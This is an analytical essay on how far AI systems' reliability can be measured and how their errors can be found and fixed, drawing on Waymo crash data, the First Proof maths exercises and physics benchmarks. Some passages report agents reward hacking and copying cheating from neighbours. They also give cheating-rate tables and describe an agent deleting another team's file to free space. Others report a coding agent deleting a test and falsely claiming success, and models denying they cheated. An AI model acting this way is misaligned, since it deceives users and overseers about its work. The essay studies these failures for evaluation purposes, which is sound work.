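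Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails in one case out of 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together in only about three cases in a million. But in experiments, the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. To find out how much more often, engineers would need to run the long test that voting was supposed to replace.

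Computers have since become much cheaper, and a million simulated copies could now complete the three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that the doubt then applies to the simulator and to whatever decides whether each output is correct; nobody is sure of a simulator to one part in a billion.

In their account, aviation's rules for software avoided the problem by requiring a very low failure rate and then, since nobody could prove that software met it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some engineers they respect think it is a mistake to assign probabilities to design faults at all. But those engineers want better development practices, and it's hard to see how anyone could compare practices without estimating how often the resulting software fails.

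### Driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, did similar arithmetic for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In the United States, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that their death rate is a fifth lower would take about 11 billion miles.

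Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has almost reached the first figure. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a driver. However, a person died in January 2025 when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The Waymo was not at fault, but national death rates include such crashes, so a fair comparison has to include them too. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

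Injuries are more informative than deaths because there are more of them. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could easily have made the 3 lower than the long-run average, but the 95 per cent upper limit on that average is only about 8. This record supports a much stronger conclusion than RAND's 11 billion miles might suggest, because Kalra and Paddock were looking for a 20 per cent difference in deaths, whereas Waymo reports a far larger difference in an event roughly 20 times as common.

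These are the company's own figures. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. It found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68 per cent below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places.

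Counting the crashes took some judgement, because companies must report minor contacts that most drivers would never mention to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the researchers judged that only 22 per cent of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles were of the kind that people normally report. Raw totals can also mislead when a fleet is growing. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, describes how Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

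This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, that conditions and the system stay the same, and that somebody notices the failures. With deep-learning systems, each assumption can easily be false.

### Failures that come together

Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic system on 1,000 scans, ten from each of 100 patients. If the system misreads one scan of an unusual chest, it will probably misread the other nine. When cases come in groups of m and the errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth roughly

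n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 scans are worth about 182, and a clean record limits the failure rate to about 1.65 per cent instead of 0.3.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, can also pick up failures from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Some of the agents cheated to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. A company that tested its agents one at a time could therefore have a long and nearly clean record, then find hundreds of them cheating in the same week.

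### New conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it is used on. It can make a system's record misleading even if the system handles each kind of case as well as before. Suppose a system gets 0.1 per cent of ordinary cases wrong and 20 per cent of difficult ones. If 1 per cent of its cases are difficult, its overall error rate is 0.3 per cent. If the difficult share rises to 10 per cent, the error rate becomes 2.1 per cent, seven times as high.

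Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, distinguish several causes. Sometimes the world changes by itself, as when the Covid-19 virus mutated and many of its early symptoms lost their value for diagnosis. Sometimes people change the world because of the system's predictions. If a government lifts a lockdown because a model forecasts few infections, people start to mix again, which changes the epidemic the model has to predict.

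Waymo's results also varied by city. According to IIHS figures reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), the cars' crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though this may mean little, since Waymo opened its service there only in 2025 and had driven few miles by the end of the study. Still, someone who knew only the Phoenix record would have expected too much of the cars in San Francisco.

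Littlewood and Strigini held that a program's reliability can be stated only for a particular environment. In 1993 engineers had no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Grote and colleagues report that researchers now have methods for predicting some shifts, but that the proofs that these methods work cover only simplified conditions.

### Questions the system has seen before

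A test is only informative about new cases if the system has not already seen the questions. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 test questions perfectly, but 900 of them were in its training data. It may have memorised those answers, so only the other 100 count as trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per cent.

Developers can also spoil a test without training their programs on it. If someone writes 100 programs that answer yes-or-no questions at random and gives them all the same 100 questions, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one will score 60 or more. Anybody who picks the best program and quotes its score will think it has some skill, though it will get about half of any fresh questions right. Scorzato thinks something like this happens across the field, since so many researchers use the same few collections of test images. Strictly, a researcher who has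 read a paper that used some test data should not test her own design on the same data, because the paper's results may have influenced her choices, but hardly anyone could follow that rule.

One remedy is to keep the questions secret so that they stay out of training data. The security company Gray Swan does this with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. The drawback is that outsiders can't check whether the questions are good.

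### When the system changes

The tracker also gives a reason not to assume that one model's record applies to another. One of its tests uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

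| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Google's highest rate here is almost eight times its lowest, so "Google's models" is far too broad a category to have a useful record. Rates can also change a lot between one version and the next. A company that had kept careful records of Claude Opus 5 would have expected far too much cheating from Opus 5.5. The rate fell in this case, but the company could not have predicted the direction of the change from the old record.

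With only 25 scenarios, the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, though even the top of that range is well below the score for Opus 5. Smaller differences may be noise. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran each model 475 times on hacking tasks and recorded cheating in 14.1 per cent of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the results don't establish that cheating fell and then rose.

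A user's record of successful use may no longer apply once the system changes. Littlewood and Strigini noted that in ordinary programs, an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and there is no limit to how bad the new fault might be. The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the program for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. This standard may be too strict for a program with one altered line, because an engineer can often see which parts the line affects. It fits neural networks better, since further training can change every weight at once.

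The user might appeal to the developer's history instead. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or five in six after four good releases. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

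Waymo's cars raise the same difficulty. The company has changed its software many times during those 271 million miles, so the record covers a series of systems, and the latest has driven only part of the distance. But the results have been steady. After 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported a 94 per cent reduction in serious crashes, which is close to the present figure. This steadiness is decent evidence that the company's process for making and checking updates works.

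### Failures that nobody counts

If users notice only a fraction d of the failures, a clean record of n uses limits the failure rate to about

3/(nd).

If users notice one in ten failures, the limit after 1,000 uses is 3 per cent. If they notice none of the failures that occur, the record shows nothing. To estimate d, the share of failures that users notice, somebody has to examine a sample of the outputs that looked fine.

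Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce looked at 8,600 real sessions with agents that write software and found that in about 2 per cent the agent seriously misrepresented its success (Zhang 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). One agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. When it could not convert one of them, it deleted that test and reported that the tests had been converted. A user who trusted that report would have recorded the session as a success.

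People who run formal tests can also miscount successes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model that completes a difficult task may have exploited a weakness in it and may lack the ability the testers wanted to measure. Most of the models that AISI caught cheating did not admit it when asked, so asking the model would be a poor way to correct the record.

### What learning theory guarantees

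Statistical learning theory gives exact conditions under which past accuracy carries over to new cases. In the basic version that Grote and colleagues set out, each example consists of an input X and its correct label Y, such as an email and the word "spam". The examples are random draws from a single probability distribution. Training selects a function f from a class F of functions, and the accuracy of f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a new draw from the same distribution.

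Suppose someone has settled on f before looking at n test examples. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its score on the test differs from its true accuracy by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

With 10,000 examples, the chance of a difference of two percentage points or more is under 0.1 per cent. The formula doesn't depend on how complicated f is or how it works.

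This changes if developers use the same examples to choose f, because the more functions they can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them fits by luck. For a class of |F| functions, a simple version of the bound is

2|F|e^(−2nε²).

If F contains 1,000 functions, going from 10,000 examples to 20,000 more than offsets the effect of F's size on the bound. But a network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, and would need about 14 billion examples to make the bound useful. Many networks now have billions of weights.

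Grote and colleagues explain this with a more general idea, the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly how much a small change in the data can change which function fits best. Deep-learning researchers increasingly search classes with unlimited capacity, for which the theory gives no interesting guarantee about accuracy on the training data. A deep network trained on pure noise can fit it very well and then fail on new data. But networks trained on real data often do well on new cases, and no widely accepted theory yet explains why.

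For deep learning, then, the guarantee worth having is the one based on fresh test data. It requires that the data be drawn at random from the population the system will face, and that developers not look at the test until they have finished making choices. Strictly, they can also use the test only once. Even then, the guarantee covers only average accuracy, which a rare but serious error barely affects.

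### Scorzato's argument from complexity

Scorzato thinks no statistical guarantee can be enough, because statistics alone cannot bound systematic error. This is just as true of physics. Scorzato finds no fundamental difference between the main sources of error in textbook science and in machine learning. Faulty measurements, inaccurate models and badly fitted parameters occur in both.

Scorzato finds a difference of degree between textbook theories and deep networks. A textbook theory relies on a few well-defined features, and much background science supports their relevance. A deep network has vastly more adjustable parameters. It also has high epistemic complexity, his term for the complexity of a model's assumptions, which he argues does not depend on the language used to state them. He concludes that this complexity makes a network's reliability harder to estimate, and that people need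 to be able to interpret a model before they can plausibly assess its reliability.

Image classifiers usually estimate how likely each answer is to be right, but these confidence scores tend to become more overconfident as the input gets less like the training data. Researchers can alter a picture in ways that people cannot see and make a classifier give it a wrong label with more than 99 per cent confidence.

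Many statisticians prefer a Bayesian approach, in which we start with a probability for each possible setting of the parameters and revise it as data come in. Theorems show that, with enough data, people who start from different probabilities will come to agree. Scorzato objects that these theorems assume a fixed model and a growing supply of data. In practice, good data are slow and expensive to collect, while a training algorithm produces millions of new models per second.

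The best reply to Scorzato starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same bound on fresh test data for every function, however complex. If a hospital tests a network with a million weights and a formula with three terms on the same 10,000 new patients, it learns the accuracy of both equally well. Simplicity also doesn't protect against systematic error, as the failure of Newton's very simple laws showed.

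This is a good answer as long as the new cases come from the same population as the test, but Scorzato can ask what happens when they don't. Suppose the formula uses a patient's age, temperature and oxygen level, and the hospital buys a new oxygen sensor. A doctor can see which term is at risk and check it. Nobody has a comparable list for the network. *Beyond Accuracy* supports this concern with experiments on two benchmarks with known causal structure. High accuracy did not ensure that a model's confident predictions depended on causes instead of irrelevant features, which are the most likely to stop predicting the outcome when conditions change.

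The hospital can still retest the network after the sensor arrives. If it checks 300 fresh cases and finds no errors, it has a new upper limit of 1 per cent on the error rate, without needing to understand the network's weights. This is enough for many ordinary uses, where cases are plentiful and the right answer soon becomes known.

Hurricane forecasters are in a worse position because, if the Gulf of Mexico becomes warmer than in any year of the training data, they cannot collect 300 new storms before they have to issue a forecast. The DeepMind model's record would then come entirely from cooler water, so they have good reason to keep running a physics-based model alongside it and to examine a storm more closely when the two disagree.

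## Whether the errors of deep-learning systems can be found

Forecasters learn within days whether they predicted a hurricane's track correctly, because they see where it comes ashore. A doctor may not discover a wrong diagnosis for years, and a mathematician may never discover a false lemma. Someone has to look for errors like these, and people know where to look mostly from the mistakes other people make.

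### Strange errors

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, imagine an oncologist who gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right and an AI system that gets 990 right. The oncologist thinks a patient can have chemotherapy, and the system's output is that the patient can't. The system's answer is better justified if only error rates matter, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the kind of error matters too. We think much as the oncologist does, so we have a fair idea of how she goes wrong, but not of how the system does.

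This can matter even to someone who only wants fewer errors. If a source makes errors at a rate e and other people catch a share c of them, errors get through at a rate of

e(1 − c).

Suppose the oncologist makes most of her errors in borderline cases, which her colleagues review anyway, and the colleagues catch 90 per cent of her errors. Of her 50 errors, 5 reach patients. If the system's 10 errors are in cases that look routine, and colleagues catch only 20 per cent, 8 reach patients. If the two had equal error rates, eight times as many of the system's errors would reach patients as of hers.

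Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people can't notice or would think irrelevant, and if anyone who knew the right answer would find it radically wrong. In an example they borrow from Humphreys, a man called Roger labels pictures of cubes correctly almost every time and then calls one a hippopotamus.

The most famous real case is a photograph of a panda. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered its pixels by amounts too small to see, and a network labelled the new picture a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Researchers call such pictures adversarial images. They work because a network adds up a huge number of small effects. Take a single unit whose output is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are the numbers that make up the image and the w's are weights. Someone who knows the weights can raise each x by ε where its weight is positive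 and lower it by ε where the weight is negative. The output then rises by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number has a weight of size 0.01 and changes by ε = 0.007, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If every change is in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. So a tester could add random noise to thousands of pictures, see no change in the labels and wrongly conclude that no small change would alter them.

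Somebody has to construct an adversarial image, but deep-learning systems also make strange errors without an attacker. ImageNet-A is a collection of ordinary photographs that researchers selected because a standard network gets them badly wrong.

A radical error is easy to catch when a person sees the input and can judge it. Anyone who looks at the panda, for example, can see that it isn't a gibbon. The danger is greater when nobody looks, or when the person looking doesn't know the answer. Rathkopf and Heinrichs describe a patient with a brain tumour whom a system diagnoses with meningitis because of some obscure pattern in the data. A neurologist might notice the mistake, but a doctor without that training might not. They also concede that it isn't clear whether a system that only reports if a disease is present can make a radical error. A missed tumour is an ordinary error, and it may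 be harder to notice than a radical one.

Humphreys suggested accepting a model only if none of its outputs is further from the truth than some limit δ, measured on a scale built from scientists' judgements of similarity. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that nobody can test every input, so nobody could be certain that a model meets the limit. The rule might also reject an accurate model with a few strange errors in favour of a less accurate one with familiar errors. The less accurate model could still be the better choice if people catch most of the familiar errors.

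### Confident wrong answers

Users would have less searching to do if systems reported low confidence when they were likely to be wrong. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Testers usually sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

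calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where group b contains n_b of the n answers. A low calibration error is not enough for finding mistakes. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and attaches "90 per cent" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user has no idea which tenth to check.

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard, described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, includes a test of overconfidence that uses Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Some of those questions are faulty. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked the exam's physics questions and five other physics tests. After they removed the flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the exam's physics part rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. A model with those scores that was 80 per cent confident throughout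 would look overconfident by about 33 points on the original questions and by about one point on the remaining ones. A high calibration error on a hard test may therefore partly reflect mistakes in the test's own answers.

Developers more often publish a hallucination rate, which is how often a model presents something false as fact. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September. The early copies gave a rate of 4.2 per cent. About three hours later the figure was 2 per cent, and the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen from 12.2 to 9.4. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Both versions show a large improvement from Sol to Astra. But a reader can't learn from a hallucination rate whether the model was less confident about its false statements than its true ones, which she needs to know to find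 the false ones.

### The First Proof exercise

Mathematicians have tried to measure how hard it is to find errors in AI proofs. In February 2026 the First Proof project published ten lemmas whose proofs its members had not released, and gave everyone a week to try proving them with AI. The original paper, *First Proof* (2026), set no formal grading scheme. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together the two companies' models solved perhaps eight of the ten.

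The mathematician Daniel Litt said that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some proofs overstated a published result they cited, and others had the crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the team had learned how difficult checking can be. He said of some mistakes, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" These mistakes are close to what Rathkopf and Heinrichs mean by strange errors. They were hard to find here because referees normally take fluent technical language as a sign that the author understands it.

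*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in which the organisers were much stricter. They ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and got 39 solutions. Thirty specialists met at Harvard to grade them. Each solution had two or three referees, and animal names replaced the systems' names. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was correct or needed only minor revisions.

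The referees repeatedly found that the solutions gave meticulous detail for routine steps but little for the hardest ones, which sometimes contained only a remark that "standard arguments" were enough or a citation of a paper that didn't contain the result. Someone who checks a few pages at random will mostly see the detailed parts and find nothing wrong. But human authors skip hard steps too, and a referee who knows this pattern can start with the hardest step. These errors were therefore more predictable than the theory of strange error suggests.

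Finding the errors took a lot of specialist labor, though. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems in OpenAI's October release. If 39 solutions need 30 specialists, one solution to each of the 372 problems would need about 286. Within four days of the release, 14 of the proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

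In the third round, in October 2026, a wrong proof could lose points, to give systems a reason to leave a problem unanswered. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and no answer scored zero. If a wrong proof scores −1 and a right one scores 1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four and Humanize none. Siege, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit five of its answers, and three of the five it did submit were correct.

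Siege's abstentions saved the referees some work, but they are evidence that it could recognize its own errors only if its unsubmitted attempts were wrong, which can't be determined from the scores. At the other extreme, First Proof (2026) reports that every proof Humanize submitted had major errors. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that a passing proof could still contain small mistakes, and that the second and third rounds shouldn't be combined into one success rate because the problems and the scoring both changed.

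### When errors become rare

Tanswell and Berg worry that people will stop noticing errors in AI proofs as the errors become rarer. Experiments on other kinds of search support this worry. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

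Experts show the same effect. Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) added mammograms with known outcomes to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. Haste may explain part of the difference. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the effect disappeared in their laboratory task when people could take back an answer they had just given. A referee who spends a week on a proof has time to reconsider, so the effect may be smaller for her than for someone who approves hundreds of AI outputs a day.

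He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested whether people can learn to catch AI errors by practising on them. The 234 participants had to decide whether hotel reviews came from real guests. They first decided alone, then saw an AI system's advice, with highlights on the ten words that had most influenced it, and made a final decision. Before some of these tasks, three of the four groups practised on eight other reviews. They judged whether the advice was right, corrected the highlighting and then saw what they had missed.

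The practice made people rely on the system less, but it didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. He and his colleagues suspect that participants saw the system's weaknesses early and then underestimated it. About half the advice in the practice set was wrong, so they may have learned to expect far more mistakes than a good system makes. A hospital that trains its staff on a collection of its system's worst errors could have the same problem. The experiment didn't vary how often the system was wrong, so it can't show whether vigilance declines as AI errors become rarer.

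A hospital could measure how vigilant its staff are by planting known errors in routine work, at a realistic rate, and counting how many they catch. Airports already do this with images of fake weapons. But planted errors only cover the kinds that somebody has already thought of. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), for instance, tests automatic graders on flawed solutions. One AI model writes each solution to earn a chosen score, and a second checks that it reads like a student's natural attempt. A grader could do well on these solutions and still miss an error that no student would make.

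### Whether one model can check another

A second AI model can check answers without getting bored, but how much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions. If their errors are independent and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, they will agree on a wrong answer about once in 1,000 questions. If instead one model is wrong half the time when the other is, and they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, they will agree on a wrong answer 30 times in 1,000. A user who trusts agreement will accept all 30 wrong answers.

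The 60 per cent figure comes from a 2025 paper on correlated errors, in which Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Those models are now old, and multiple-choice questions leave few ways to be wrong, so the figure may not apply to today's models on open-ended questions.

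*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in physics. One problem concerned a four-dimensional spacetime, but the closest published paper treated five dimensions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 both used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. Without web access, those two and DeepSeek's model all calculated the lengths of curves when the problem required the areas of surfaces. A user who took a majority vote among these three models, each from a different company, would have accepted the wrong method.

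The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, missed one problem when it had web access, and the other four missed that problem too. Given how many each of them missed overall, the chance of this would be about 0.7 per cent if their failures were independent. But the problem was odd. It asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution depended on a loose reading of the question. Engineers likewise found that separately written programs fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone.

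A second model can help find errors even if it shares some of the first model's errors, though it helps less. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), an AI system searching for proofs reported that it had settled a problem with the value 3/5 and that a known limit of 2/3 was too loose. Both claims were false. The proof came from a run of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a Gemini checker still found fatal flaws and rejected it. A GPT checker also rejected it. The record showed a third rejection, from Claude, but Claude had only returned a software error. The program stored that error as a "no", so the record suggested three independent judgements when there were two.

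In the third round of First Proof, ProofCouncil, which draws on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, solved nine problems, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Seven of ProofCouncil's solutions had adequate citations, compared with four of Astra's. This suggests that combining models helps, but ProofCouncil cost about 50 times as much to run, and some of the gain may come from using more computation.

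A model checking its own work has the same blind spots it had when producing it, and it may also fail to use abilities it has. Ken Tsui reported in 2025 that 14 language models often failed to correct errors in their own earlier text, although they could correct the same errors when a user supplied them. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed almost 90 per cent of these failures, so the models could often recognise the mistake when prompted to look. More recent models reason at length before they answer and probably do better. A Gemini checker did catch the false proof from the Gemini run.

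Testing an automatic checker requires proofs whose errors are already known, and there are few of these at research level. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test from the second round of First Proof. Dropping one weak system and keeping only proofs with clear and unanimous verdicts left 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed. Even if a checker rejected all 13, it could still miss up to about a fifth of flawed proofs, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

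### Models that found the experts' errors

People sometimes think a model has made an error when the error is their own. In *TheoPhysEval*, physicists supplied the 50 problems and their solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and each answer was a number, or a short series of numbers, that was hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, the corrected solution matched Astra's answer.

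Ansari and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. From three tests based on public exercises, they selected the questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. Physicists examined 152 such cases and attributed 148 to faults in the question, the official answer or the grading program, and four to the model. In one question about a rope around three balls, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The official answer was √6P/18, which is equal, but the grading program gave the model no marks.

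People found these errors because two calculations disagreed. A physicist could then go through both and find where they differed, without first deciding whether the expert or the model was more reliable. But people rechecked only the answers that didn't match, so if a model and an official solution had contained the same error, the answer would have received full marks without being rechecked.

The mistakes models make in physics are mostly of familiar kinds. *PHYRD* (2026) sorted 211 wrong answers that five models gave when reproducing published research. Of these, 84 were slips in calculation such as a wrong sign, 70 misused a concept or formula, 47 left out something the question required, and 10 asserted a step without proving it. Physicists have checks for all of these. GPT-5.6 Sol made the fewest errors, but 20 of its 31 were omissions, which readers can easily overlook because there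 is no wrong line to find. This pattern may not be general, since omissions were only 3 of the same model's 12 errors on a task where it could use tools to extend published research.

### Judging research proposals

Models do much worse when there is nothing to calculate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs.

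They estimate that other researchers would agree with these judgements 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points, so it may have done little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

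Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69 per cent. If those pairs are part of the 92, it agreed with them on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

When a model and a researcher disagree, either may be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, people rechecked the calculation after a disagreement, and several times they found that the expert was wrong. *TASTE* counts every disagreement against the model. Nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which would succeed, so the test measures agreement with experienced people. Their judgement is probably more reliable than the models', but before the discussions they agreed with one another only about 53 per cent of the time.

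In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models to judge 1,099 real research proposals, also using reviewers' opinions as a stand-in for the truth. The models showed a persistent bias towards optimism, tending to accept methods that reviewers considered unsound. If several models share that bias, consulting more of them will make the verdict look firmer without making it more accurate.

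### Which tasks hide errors

The difficulty of a task is a poor guide to whether people will find a system's errors. The problems in *TheoPhysEval* were too specialised for most physicists, but people could spot a wrong answer as soon as a second calculation gave a different number. Choosing between two proposals takes minutes, but people may never discover that the choice was wrong. Similarly, Anthropic considers AI agents that do alignment research comparatively safe where an objective benchmark can measure whether a fix works, and more dangerous where flawed human judgement might miss their errors.

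The errors in a long written argument are on the page, but finding them takes close reading. Specialists found many in the First Proof solutions this way. A person can spot an image classifier's strange error at a glance if they look at the picture and know what it shows. But when a system labels millions of pictures overnight, equally absurd mistakes can go unnoticed.

Two systems in the same hospital can differ in how easily their errors can be found. One predicts which patients will return within 30 days, and after a month the staff can compare every prediction with what happened. The other advises which patients should have an operation. If the doctors follow its advice not to operate, they will never see how those patients would have done with surgery, so the records won't show when that advice was wrong. To find these errors, the hospital would have to operate on some of the patients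 the system advised against operating on, perhaps in a trial limited to cases where doctors are unsure.

Users can sometimes ask for an output that is easier to check. For example, a laboratory choosing between two projects can ask a model what a small pilot experiment will show, then run the pilot to see whether the model was right. If it asks which project is better, it can compare the answer only with its own opinion.

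## Whether the errors can be corrected once found

Computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote in 2019 that deep learning gives the right results most of the time, but that when it fails, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong" or what to repair. The fault could lie in the program or the method, or the environment could have changed. Durán turns this remark into three classes of error. The first includes miscalculations, such as a number too large for its format. The second covers unsuitable methods and concepts, such as the category "criminal" in the face classifier, and the third covers changes in the world, such as the arrival of face masks.

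These errors can occur together, which makes them hard to isolate. Ariane 5's software miscalculated, but only because the rocket flew differently from Ariane 4. Investigators could still trace the failure to one step in one module, and Durán thinks formal verification of that module would have revealed the problem before the launch.

Users of deep learning can sometimes do better than Pearl suggests. If a hospital's system starts missing tumours, the staff can run it again on last year's scans. If it does as well as it did then, something about the new scans or patients has probably changed. If it does worse, somebody has probably altered the program or its settings. If the system was always bad at this kind of tumour, the staff will see that too, as long as the old scans include some. But the staff can't learn from this what to change inside the network.

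### Why a repair can spread

In ordinary software, a programmer who finds the faulty line can rewrite it, which is how Lean's developers repaired the kernel within three days of the false Collatz disproof. A neural network that makes errors on tumours near the collarbone has no such line to rewrite, because the weights that determine its output for those scans also affect its output for all the others.

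Correcting one error can make right answers wrong, even in a single unit with two weights. Suppose the unit's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. It gives 2 for the input (1, 0), 3 for (0, 1) and 5 for (1, 1). The first two answers are right, but the third should be 7. Adding 1 to each weight corrects the third answer but changes the other two to 3 and 4. Adding 2 to w₂ alone also corrects the third and leaves the first at 2, but it changes the second to 5. No pair of weights gives all three right answers, because the third output is always the sum of the other two.

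For a unit like this with any number of weights, the smallest change that moves the output for an input x by an amount r also moves the output for another input z by

r(x·z)/(x·x),

where x·z means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The more z resembles x in this sense, the more the repair disturbs it.

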